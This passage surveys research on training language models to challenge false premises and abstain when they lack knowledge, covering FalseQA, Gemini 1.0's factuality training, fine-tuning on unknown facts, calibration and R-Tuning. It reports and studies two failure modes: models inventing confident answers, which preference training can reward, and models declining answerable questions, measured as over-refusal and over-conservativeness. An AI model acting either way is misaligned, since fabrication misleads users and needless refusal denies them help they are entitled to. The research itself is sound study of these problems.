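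*(QA)2* (Kim, Htut and colleagues, 2023) is a smaller test built from real search queries. Its abstract also uses the example of when Marie Curie discovered uranium. Human raters judged the models' answers, and their ratings confirmed that the models of the time struggled. The data set has 570 questions for evaluation and 32 for adapting a system to the task. Half of the questions in each group contain a false presupposition, so the test can also be used to check whether a system disputes true premises.

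*PreWoMe* (Han, Park and Lee, 2023) prompted a language model to list a question's presuppositions, comment on them and then respond. Its test on (QA)2 used only the 285 evaluation questions with false presuppositions, so it could not show whether the method would also object to sound questions.

### FalseQA: teaching a model to use what it knows

The Reddit questions are hard because the model may lack the knowledge to recognize that the premise is wrong. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that language models can accept a false premise even when they have the knowledge to reject it. When asked whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, GPT-3 answered yes, and Bloom, another large model, answered that they were smaller. Yet both models, and the two other large models tested, answered no when asked whether tigers lay eggs.

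Hu and colleagues offered an explanation close to OpenAI's, that people rarely write questions with obviously false premises, so ordinary training text contains few examples of how to respond to them. To test this, they built FalseQA, a data set of 2,365 such questions. Twenty annotators wrote the questions from prompt words, covering eight kinds of error. For example, "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" refers to an event that did not happen, and "How to sit down while walking?" contradicts itself.

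A model trained only on these questions might learn to recognise the annotators' writing style instead of the false premise. The annotators therefore changed as little as possible in each question to make its premise true. They changed "List a software that is developed by Edison" to "List a software that is developed by Bill Gates". A model can tell the two apart only by using facts about Edison and Gates. The annotators also answered each question with a true premise and explained what was wrong with each false premise. The explanation had to do more than negate the premise. For the Edison question, they wrote that he was an inventor in physics, not a computer scientist.

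The team then fine-tuned existing models on up to 1,187 of these pairs. About 256 false-premise examples were enough for models with more than a billion parameters to distinguish the two kinds of question with over 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models could also generate reasonable explanations. MACAW, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, had answered "Yes" to the question about tigers' eggs. After fine-tuning, it replied that tigers don't lay eggs and chickens do.

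This is good evidence that models lacked examples more than knowledge, at least where the premise is absurd. Fine-tuning on 256 examples, mostly about other things, would be unlikely to teach a model hundreds of new facts about animals, inventors and companies. But MACAW does not fit this explanation perfectly. Before fine-tuning, its output was that tigers lay eggs even when the question was direct, so in that case the training did more than get it to use a fact it could already state.

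A model with 70 per cent accuracy may still wrongly challenge some sound questions. Training on a narrow task can also make a model worse at what it did before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A model trained to find fault with questions may therefore challenge sound ones or become worse at answering them. Hu and colleagues dealt with this by mixing a few general questions and their answers into the training data, a technique known as replay. The model then identified 86.7 per cent of the false-premise questions in FalseQA while challenging only 1.4 per cent of the general ones.

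The second figure matters because most questions are sound. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found false premises in about 13 per cent. Given 1,000 questions with that mix, a model with the FalseQA rates would challenge 113 of the 130 false premises and 12 of the 870 sound questions. If it instead challenged 30 per cent of the sound questions, it would make 261 false challenges, more than twice the number of correct ones.

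Results in real conversations would probably be less favourable than the first calculation suggests. FalseQA contains deliberately obvious mistakes, while the general questions came from elsewhere and may have been easy to recognise by their style. The altered questions are a harder test because they closely resemble the false-premise ones. Training on questions about tigers' eggs also would not teach a model which objects the forces in Newton's third law act on.

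### Gemini 1.0: three behaviours to train

Google trained Gemini 1.0, a commercial model released in December 2023, to handle such questions. After pretraining, the model went through SFT and RLHF. *Gemini* reports that part of this training targeted three behaviours related to factual reliability.

The first is attribution to a supplied context. If a user asks for a response based on a particular source, everything in the response should come from that source. This covers summarising a document, answering questions about a book, turning part of a meeting transcript into an email, and adding detailed citations to supplied snippets, as GopherCite did.

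The second behaviour is accuracy in closed-book answers, which means the model should not invent facts when the prompt supplies no source. Some of these prompts are simple questions, such as who is prime minister of India. Others ask for creative work that depends on facts, such as a 500-word speech in favour of renewable energy.

The third is hedging on unanswerable prompts, where Gemini should say that it cannot answer. Google's examples include open-book questions whose answer is not in the supplied text, such as the one about the whaling treaty. They also include false-premise questions, for which the team cites Hu and colleagues' data set. Gemini had no search tool in these experiments, so it could not look up an answer or check a premise.

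Google built SFT data sets for each behaviour. The company does not describe their contents, but a later revision of *Gemini* explains how it produced SFT examples in general. Human experts wrote some responses and models generated others, which people sometimes revised or reviewed. The team found that the quality of the examples mattered more than their number, especially for larger models. It chose the proportions of different kinds of data by training smaller models on various mixtures and measuring their helpfulness and faults.

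For RLHF, raters compared responses to the same prompt and gave feedback on individual responses. Google notes that people often find it easier to choose between responses than to write an ideal one. This is useful for false premises, since a rater may recognise a good correction without being able to write one. The team alternated between training Gemini against the reward model and improving the reward model with new feedback.

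### One reward from several scores

A reward model that returns a single score for overall quality can hide a conflict. An invented explanation of why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity may look helpful because it answers the question, even though it is false. Google's reward model was "multi-headed", meaning that one network produces several scores. The December 2023 version of the report says that the team used a weighted sum of scores for helpfulness, factuality and safety. It does not say exactly where in the training the sum was applied, but the simplest version would give each response the reward

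R = w_h × h + w_f × f + w_s × s

where h, f and s are the three scores and the w's are weights that the developer chooses. Google did not publish its weights. The following example uses invented scores to show why they matter. It fixes the helpfulness weight at 1 and leaves out safety, since none of the responses is dangerous.

| Response | h | f | Reward if w_f = 0.25 | Reward if w_f = 1 | Reward if w_f = 3 |
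|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein question: invented explanation | 3 | −2 | 2.5 | 1 | −3 |
| Einstein question: premise correction | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 |
| Ordinary question: good answer with one doubtful date | 3 | −1 | 2.75 | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary question: "I cannot answer that" | −2 | 1 | −1.75 | −1 | 1 |

With a factuality weight of 0.25, the invented explanation earns more than the correction, so training would encourage the model to go along with false premises. With a weight of 3, the correction earns much more than the invented explanation, but refusing to answer an ordinary question also earns more than answering it. A weight of 1 favours the better response in both cases. A developer has to find a weight that works across millions of prompts, and a change that improves answers to one kind of prompt may worsen answers to another.

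The reward model's training data can cause a related problem. If refusals are preferred in every comparison, the reward model may learn to reward the words "I cannot help with that" regardless of the prompt. Google says it was critical to balance examples where a refusal was preferred with examples where a helpful response was preferred. These refusals were included "for safety reasons", so they concern harmful requests rather than gaps in knowledge. The same reasoning applies to abstention, but Google does not say whether it balanced its hedging examples with similar prompts that the model should answer.

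### What changed, and by how much

Google tested the training on Gemini Pro, the middle size, using a separate set of prompts for each behaviour. It compared the final model with a version given instruction training but no training aimed at factuality. Human annotators checked each closed-book response for errors and judged attribution by the AIS standard. An automatic system judged whether the model hedged correctly. The table gives results from the later revision, with 95 per cent confidence intervals where Google reports them.

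| Measure | Without factuality training | Final model | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book responses with inaccuracies | 6.7% (5.8 to 7.8) | 3.8% (3.1 to 4.8) | −43% |
| Responses meeting the AIS standard | 40.2% (37.9 to 42.5) | 60.0% (57.6 to 62.1) | +49% |
| Accurate hedging | 0% | 69.3% | – |

Inaccuracy fell from 6.7 to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 43 per cent, which the text beside the table slightly overstates as "halved". That wording is unchanged from the December 2023 version, where it fitted better because inaccuracy fell from 7.9 to 3.4 per cent, a reduction of 57 per cent. The intervals around the newer figures are wide enough that the true reduction could well be a half, but they do not overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

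Attribution rose from 40.2 to 60.0 per cent, a gain of 19.8 percentage points. The claim that it "increased by 50%" is accurate as a relative change, which is about 49 per cent. Four in ten responses still failed the AIS standard after training, though AIS is strict enough that a single unsupported detail fails a long summary.

Hedging improved the most, but its figures are the hardest to interpret. Google gives no confidence interval for hedging and does not say how many prompts it used. The widths of the intervals for the other measures suggest roughly 2,000 responses each, if every response counts as an independent trial. The starting score of exactly zero is also surprising for a model that had already had instruction training. Google may have chosen prompts on which earlier versions had failed, or the automatic check may have recognised only certain kinds of response. Either would make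 the improvement look larger than it would be on a fresh sample of unanswerable questions.

The single score also combines abstention with premise correction, so it does not show how often Gemini explained that a premise was false and how often it only declined to answer.

### What the comparison leaves open

Google reports results only for the start and end of the process, so nobody outside the company can tell how much SFT and RLHF each contributed. Results for the model after the targeted SFT but before RLHF, like those DeepMind had published for GopherCite, would have helped. Google says that RLHF generally improved Gemini beyond SFT alone, but it gives no separate figures for the three factual behaviours. A developer with a limited budget therefore can't learn from the experiment whether a few thousand good examples would be enough or the far more elaborate reward model is necessary.

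The training data and the test prompts are also private, so other researchers cannot check how closely they resemble each other. If both consisted of absurd questions like those in FalseQA, the hedging score of 69.3 per cent would be little evidence of how well the model handles subtle mistakes like those in the Reddit questions. The score would be much more impressive if the test contained many subtle mistakes.

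The most serious omission is how often Gemini hedges needlessly. A model that declined 69.3 per cent of all prompts at random would get the same hedging score. The closed-book results do not rule out more hedging either, because they measure the share of responses with inaccuracies, and a response that declines to answer presumably has none. If the untrained version had declined 43 per cent of the closed-book prompts at random, its inaccuracy rate would have fallen from 6.7 to 3.8 per cent, even though the answers it did give would have been no more accurate.

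Gemini probably did not achieve its results by constantly declining ordinary requests. In separate comparisons, raters preferred the instruction-trained Gemini Pro to Google's earlier PaLM 2 model 59.2 per cent of the time for following instructions and 65.0 per cent of the time for creative writing. A model that declined so often would probably have lost. But those comparisons would not reveal whether a model needlessly declined, say, one factual question in twenty. Google could have measured this by pairing each unanswerable prompt with a similar answerable one, as Hu and colleagues had done in FalseQA, and reporting how often Gemini hedged on each.

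## 2023 to 2025: Why fine-tuning can teach a model to guess

The models that Hu and colleagues trained mostly had the facts they needed to reject a false premise, so a few hundred examples were enough to teach them to use those facts. The same kind of training may do harm when a model lacks the fact behind an example. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained why in a 2023 talk summarised by The Decoder, a technology news site.

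Schulman pictured a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts from its training data. Fine-tuning teaches it to answer questions from this graph. A training example that asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "sci-fi" teaches the model to retrieve that fact, if the graph already contains it. But if another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and *Solo* isn't in the graph, the model learns to produce a plausible title.

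Both answers are correct. The annotator knew them or looked them up, but could not see which facts the model had learned. Conversely, if an annotator writes "I don't know" for a question the model could have answered, the example trains the model to withhold answers it could give.

The problem remains when another model writes the examples, as with Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers trained on an OpenAI model's outputs. Schulman predicted that a small model trained this way would learn to state invented facts (hallucinate) more often, because it would be imitating answers that depend on facts it lacks.

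### The case for reinforcement learning

Schulman thought SFT could teach a model how to express doubt, challenge a premise or admit a mistake, but not when to do so. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. If it guesses at facts it hasn't learned, most of its guesses will be wrong and score badly, so it can learn to answer only when it tends to be right.

Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) restated the argument and limited it to closed-book factual questions. Goldberg thought imitation works well when the answer is in a supplied text. But if a model is trained on a closed-book question whose answer it doesn't know, he thought it might memorise that one answer, which is harmless but does little for other questions, or generalise and learn to make things up. Developers don't know which facts a model has, so they cannot leave out the harmful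 examples. He concluded that they must use reinforcement learning.

He also saw a difficulty with it, since a model that never writes "I don't know" can never earn a reward for doing so. He suggested starting with SFT on examples of abstention, then giving a high reward for correct answers, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strong penalty for errors. He warned that the model might still abstain too often.

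Some readers doubted Goldberg's claim. One pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT evaluation, SFT models hallucinated less than both GPT-3 and the models trained with RLHF. But that evaluation covered tasks such as summarising, where the facts are in the prompt, so it did not test the claim. Another reader argued that training all of a model's parameters could store the missing fact, as pretraining does.

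### What happens when a model learns unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model. To estimate how reliably it could answer questions about each fact, they first asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time taking the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was correct, which was true of 36 per cent of facts, including the location of a place called Benedict. Another 24 per cent were "highly known", meaning the most likely answer was right every time.

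The team then fine-tuned the model on data sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. It then fell as the model learned the rest. A simple formula fitted the results well:

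accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4 points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0 per cent to 38.8 per cent after 50 passes.

The damage was greatest when every training example was unknown. In that case, accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6 per cent at the best stopping point to 55.8 per cent at the end of training. Unknown examples also made the model worse at types of question not in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without using its knowledge.

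Later work suggests another explanation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in models from the Qwen and Llama families. The table gives results for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. "Attention layers" are the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another.

| Training | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on known facts kept out of training |
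|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Known and unknown facts, all parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and unknown facts, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Goldberg's reader was right that full fine-tuning can store new facts, but storing them damaged old ones. The model in the last row does not fit Schulman's explanation well. It was trained on just as many answers that were new to it, yet it lost little accuracy, apparently because it failed to learn them.

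Kaplan and colleagues also taught models invented facts. Learning facts about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", led the models to make mistakes about real places, but learning a million facts about places named with random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42", did almost no harm. A general habit of guessing should not depend on what the names look like, so they attribute most of the damage to interference, in which new facts disrupt similar ones already stored. Penalizing the model for drifting from its earlier outputs, much like the KL penalty in RLHF, reduced the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2.

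These results concern facts the model used to know. Schulman also worried about questions it could never have answered, and accuracy on known facts is little evidence of how a model handles those. Gekhman and colleagues came closer to testing this. They took a data set in which half the questions had answers the model didn't know, and replaced those answers with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the results per 100 test questions were roughly as follows.

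| Outcome | Original answers | Unknown answers changed to "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43 | 36 |
| Wrong | 57 | 22 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 41 |

The change prevented about 35 wrong answers but also 7 correct ones. Accuracy on attempted questions stayed at 61.8 per cent with longer training. R-Tuning, a method from 2023, builds on the same idea.

### Models copy the answers to unfamiliar questions

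Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model fine-tuned on questions beyond its knowledge learns what the answers are usually like, and gives this "blind guess" whenever a new question is unfamiliar. Learning the typical answer reduces its training loss even though it cannot work out which answer belongs to which question.

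In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In the first copy's training data, the answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, and the answers to the other questions were still spread evenly. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread, while the second's approached half B and half C.

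The team then fine-tuned the same base model on trivia questions with three sets of training answers.

| Training answers | Effect as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answers to every question | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned regardless of familiarity | Little change in how often the model said "I don't know" |

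Training on correct answers to unfamiliar questions taught the model to guess, while training on abstentions assigned regardless of what it knew taught it to abstain even on familiar questions. These results support both halves of Schulman's argument.

But the middle row is evidence against Goldberg's claim that SFT cannot teach a model when to abstain, because SFT did so once the labels reflected what the model knew. Goldberg argued for reinforcement learning on the grounds that developers don't have that information, but they can estimate it by sampling the model's answers. This takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues generated more than 15 million answers to classify their data. Reinforcement learning gathers similar information during training, because it scores the model's own attempts.

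Whether a model learns to abstain still depends on the reward. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, a guess could not score worse than abstaining, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, it increasingly abstained. In that case, answering is worthwhile only if the expected score, 2p − 3(1 − p), is above zero, where p is the chance that the answer is right. This requires p to be above 60 per cent.

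Reward models can guess too. When Kang and colleagues trained one on data in which every unfamiliar answer was correct, it tended to score unfamiliar answers as correct even when they were wrong. Reinforcement learning with such a reward model would encourage a language model to make up answers. To avoid this, the team trained a reward model on answers sampled from the same pretrained model it was built from. Those answers were mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so the reward model learned to give low scores to answers on such subjects.

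For biographies, 47 per cent of the model's factual claims were true after SFT, 53 per cent after reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, and 64 per cent with the cautious one. For plot summaries, the figures were 45, 54 and 80 per cent. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old American puppet show, the SFT model described a yellow dog living with a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious reward wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets. This was still wrong about the films, but it included far fewer invented details.

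An automatic fact-checker supplied the labels for these reward models, so the experiments do not show whether human raters, whom RLHF relies on, can teach a model where its knowledge ends.

### How raters can reward confidence

Schulman also recognised that people who can't check a claim approve "what's convincing, what sounds right". This problem had led OpenAI and DeepMind to show raters quotations. Mitchell similarly observes in a doctoral dissertation that annotators often prefer the more eloquent answer to the more factual one.

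RLHF can turn a moderate preference of this kind into a strong habit. Suppose raters prefer a confident invention to "I don't know" 70 per cent of the time. The reward model's loss is smallest when σ(score gap) equals 0.7, which means the invention scores about 0.85 points more. If reinforcement learning then fully optimises the reward minus the KL penalty, it multiplies the odds of inventing an answer rather than abstaining by

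e^(0.85 ÷ β)

With β at 0.2, this is about 69. A model that had been equally likely to choose either would now choose the invention almost 99 per cent of the time. Real training may stop well short of this, but it pushes the model in the same direction.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compares four existing models and reports a shift of this kind in the confidence they express. SFT models gave a wide range of confidence ratings for their answers, while versions with further preference training mostly gave high ones. This held for both RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on work with Adam Kalai and others, Vempala argues that training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error would also encourage guessing.

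### Why confidence stops matching accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report plotted confidence against accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was close to perfectly calibrated, but the model was less well calibrated after post-training (the fine-tuning and RLHF that follow pretraining). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this result as evidence that post-training can harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

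In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the finding to answers in a model's own words. They sampled many answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably well calibrated, and neither were pretrained models that reasoned step by step before answering.

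Nakkiran and colleagues explain why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. If a model gives 70 per cent of its probability to answers that are right only 60 per cent of the time, it can reduce its loss by making those answers less likely. This adjustment is easy enough that the model should learn it during pretraining.

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can damage the match between how often a model gives an answer and how likely that answer is to be right, even if every rating is accurate. Suppose one answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right and another has 40 per cent. A model that gives each answer in proportion to its chance of being right will be correct 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always gives the likelier answer will be correct 60 per cent of the time, so it earns more reward, but its samples now suggest complete certainty.

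Fine-tuning can greatly worsen a model's calibration. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 21.2 percentage points for GPT-4o. Using a small pretrained model to adjust GPT-4o's confidence reduced the gap to 7.0 points. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with SFT and DPO, the same method reduced the gap from 25.2 to 5.4 points. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found the worst calibration in a DPO-trained model.

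Better calibration would not by itself make a model abstain. A user who sees only one answer cannot tell that the model would have given a different one on half of its attempts. Some part of the system has to use that uncertainty to decide whether to answer.

### How models recognise what they know

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found signals inside models that could inform the decision to answer or decline. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong.

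At each word, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. Ferrando and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this state down into simpler components, each with its own direction. One direction was active mainly for known names, such as the film *12 Angry Men*, and another mainly for unknown ones, such as the invented *20 Angry Men*. To find out whether these directions affected the model's behaviour, the team changed the internal state x as follows:

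x_new = x + αd

Here d is the direction and α is the strength of the change. Adding the unknown-name direction made the smaller, 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. These changes were about twice the usual size of the internal state, so they do not show how strongly the directions act in normal use. But refusals fell sharply when the researchers stopped the model from writing to the unknown-name direction, which suggests that the model normally relies on this direction to refuse. The effects were weaker in the larger model.

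Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the pretrained model, before chat training. This fits Schulman's view that models can already estimate whether they know the answer to a simple question. Fine-tuning may only need to connect that estimate to the decision to abstain.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a "can't answer" pathway is active by default and recognition of a name switches it off. The model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" signal, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

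This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact in question. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. His name had partly activated the recognition signals, which suppressed the "can't answer" pathway. When the researchers weakened those signals enough, the model declined instead. However, the account is incomplete, because activating the "unknown name" signal was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

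The same weakness may affect false-premise questions. The "can't answer" signals are also active when the model questions a premise, so a familiar name, such as Einstein's, might suppress a correction the model has the knowledge to make.

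## 2023 to 2024: Teaching "I don't know" from the model's own errors

An annotator cannot see which facts a model has learned, but a developer can learn a good deal by giving the model a test. In 2023 and 2024, several groups built training data this way, and their methods share a recipe:

1. Ask the model each training question, once or several times.
2. Compare its answers with the answer key.
3. Label the question "known" if enough of the answers are right, and "unknown" if not.
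4. Keep a correct answer as the target for each known question, and write an admission of doubt or ignorance into the target for each unknown one.
5. Fine-tune the model on the result.

The model then no longer learns to give confident answers to questions beyond its knowledge, which is what teaches it to guess.

### Where to draw the line

The third step does not specify how many correct answers are enough. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 4 of 10 samples. The table shows what happens under two thresholds, assuming the model learns exactly what it is trained to do.

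| Threshold | Label | Training target | Result on ten similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Known | One of its correct answers | About 4 right and 6 wrong |
| 0.5 | Unknown | "I don't know" | 10 abstentions, about 4 of them over-refusals |

Choosing a threshold is in effect judging how bad errors are. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns none and a wrong answer loses c points, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). Thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 therefore correspond to penalties of about 0.43, 1 and 9 points.

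Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. If the model's true chance of answering correctly is 40 per cent, it will still get five or more right out of ten about 37 per cent of the time, and the question will then count as "known" under the 0.5 threshold by chance.

### R-Tuning

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, used a simple version of the recipe. They asked a pretrained model each question once, then put the question in a "certain" set if the model's answer matched the answer key and in an "uncertain" set if it didn't. They kept the correct answer as the target in both sets, but added a line asking whether the model was sure, followed by "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.

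The model therefore still trains on correct answers it did not know, though with a warning attached. Zhang and colleagues made only one pass through the data, which probably limited the damage, since Gekhman and colleagues found that accuracy fell only after many passes.

At test time, the model answers and then says whether it is sure. The researchers combined the probabilities of the answer and of "sure" into a confidence value, and used average precision to measure how well this value ranked right answers above wrong ones. They sorted the answers from most to least confident, found the share that were right from the top of the list down to each right answer, and averaged those shares. If two of four answers are right, the score is 100 per cent when they come first and 42 per cent (the average of 1/3 and 2/4) when they come last.

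An unsupervised variant sorts the questions without an answer key. It samples ten answers to each question and calculates their entropy,

u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

where p(a) is the share of samples that give answer a. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, and an even split between two answers has an entropy of 0.69. The half of the questions with the highest entropy form the uncertain set. The weakness of this method is that a model can give the same wrong answer ten times.

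The table gives average precision for LLaMA 13B, the largest model tested. ParaRel has short factual questions, such as which country a politician is a citizen of, and MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions.

| Test questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | R-Tuning | R-Tuning with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, domains used in training | 94.0 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| ParaRel, other domains | 64.1 | 77.3 | 80.9 |
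| MMLU, domains used in training | 51.9 | 68.9 | 66.0 |
| MMLU, other domains | 67.4 | 77.4 | 72.7 |

Smaller models gained less from R-Tuning. On unfamiliar ParaRel domains, the 7-billion-parameter model scored lower with R-Tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning (74.6 against 78.1). When models trained on a mixture of five data sets were tested on HaluEval, which was not in the mixture, R-Tuning again ranked answers better than ordinary fine-tuning.

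Average precision does not show how many questions a model declines, but the results of a second variant do. This variant replaces the answer to each uncertain question with a phrase such as "The answer is unknown". The next table converts its results for the 13B model on ParaRel into outcomes per 100 questions.

| Outcome | Familiar domains, ordinary | Familiar domains, replacement | Other domains, ordinary | Other domains, replacement |
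|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67 | 38 | 42 | 23 |
| Wrong | 33 | 6 | 58 | 7 |
| Declined | 0 | 56 | 0 | 70 |

In familiar domains, training the model to say "I don't know" removed about as many right answers as wrong ones. Part of the reason is that the labels came from the pretrained model, which got only 42 per cent of these questions right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised that to 67 per cent, so the model could have answered many of the questions labelled unknown after fine-tuning. The trade-off was much better in other domains, where the model gave 51 fewer wrong answers and 19 fewer right ones.

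Zhang and colleagues also tested R-Tuning on questions with no correct answer, such as why mice can catch cats or how long the non-existent "Leogoteo" lives in the wild. Across three data sets and three model sizes, models trained with R-Tuning refused 87 to 99 per cent of them. Ordinary fine-tuned models refused at most 35 per cent, even though their prompts allowed them to refuse.

These tests used only unanswerable questions, so a model that expressed doubt about every question would have scored 100 per cent. Expressing doubt also doesn't correct a false premise, such as the idea that mice catch cats. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested other fine-tuning methods on a benchmark that pairs unanswerable questions with answerable ones. The method that led to the most refusals identified the most unanswerable questions but had the lowest precision.

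### Alignment for Honesty

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) measured both effects of the training by comparing each model's answers before and after it. Its over-conservativeness score is the share of the original model's correctly answered questions that the trained model declines, so it comes closer to the strict meaning of over-refusal than the usual formula does.

Their prudence score covers the questions that the original model did not answer correctly. It leaves out any that the trained model now gets right, and is the share of the remainder on which the trained model abstains. The two scores combine into an honesty score:

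honesty = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness)

A model that never abstains scores 50 per cent, and so does one that always abstains.

The team trained Llama 2 Chat 13B on 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, after sampling ten answers to each. They compared three ways of writing the targets. The question with 4 right answers out of 10 shows how they differ:

- **Absolute** uses a threshold of 0.1, so the target is one of the model's correct answers.
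- **Confidence** uses the same threshold but puts the model's success rate before the answer, as in "I'm only about 40% confident", or an equivalent in words.
- **Multisample** includes the question ten times, four times with a correct answer and six times with "I don't know".

The table gives TriviaQA results as percentages. Accuracy is the share of all questions for which the response contains the right answer.

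| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Fine-tuning with the key's answers to unknown questions | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 71.5 |
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Absolute | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| Confidence, in numbers | 61.1 | 12.4 | 74.4 | 69.8 |
| Confidence, in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
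| Multisample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

Absolute treats a question the model gets right once in ten attempts like one it always gets right. The other two methods preserve the difference, which is probably why they make the model more prudent. Expressing confidence in words seems to offer the best trade-off, since it barely reduced accuracy. Multisample made the model most prudent, but over-conservativeness rose to 24.4 per cent on a set of real Google searches.

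Yang and colleagues also wrote a test of 1,000 easy questions, all of which the original model could answer. Fine-tuning on the answer key reduced accuracy on them from 100 to 87.7 per cent, while the honesty methods kept it at about 96 per cent. The larger drop supports Schulman's warning about training on answers a model does not know. Training barely reduced helpfulness on writing, coding and similar tasks. GPT-4 rated the original model 8.62 out of 10 and the two trained models it judged 8.61 and 8.56.

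### Preference training after SFT

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question, but set their threshold at the opposite extreme, counting a question as known only if all ten answers were right. By that standard, 45 per cent of the 11,313 test questions counted as known for Llama 2 7B Chat. The team used the resulting "I don't know" data to compare several training methods.

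SFT trained the model directly on the data. For preference training, the team ran SFT on half of the data, then sampled the model's responses to the other half and paired them. In each pair, a correct answer ranked above "I don't know" if the question was known, and "I don't know" ranked above a wrong answer if it was unknown. DPO trained the model directly on these pairs. The team also trained a reward model on them and used it either to pick the best of ten responses or to score responses for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

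In the table, a justified abstention is one on a question labelled unknown. All figures are percentages of the test questions.

| Method | TriviaQA: correct answers | TriviaQA: justified abstentions | TriviaQA: total | NaturalQuestions: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 | 61.5 |
| SFT | 28.6 | 46.2 | 74.8 | 69.9 |
| DPO | 39.3 | 38.6 | 77.9 | 66.5 |
| Best of 10 | 38.4 | 40.6 | 79.0 | 68.0 |
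| PPO | 35.9 | 40.6 | 76.5 | 65.2 |

After SFT, the model declined 65 per cent of the TriviaQA questions, including 43 per cent of those it had previously answered correctly ten times out of ten. When it answered, it was right 83 per cent of the time.

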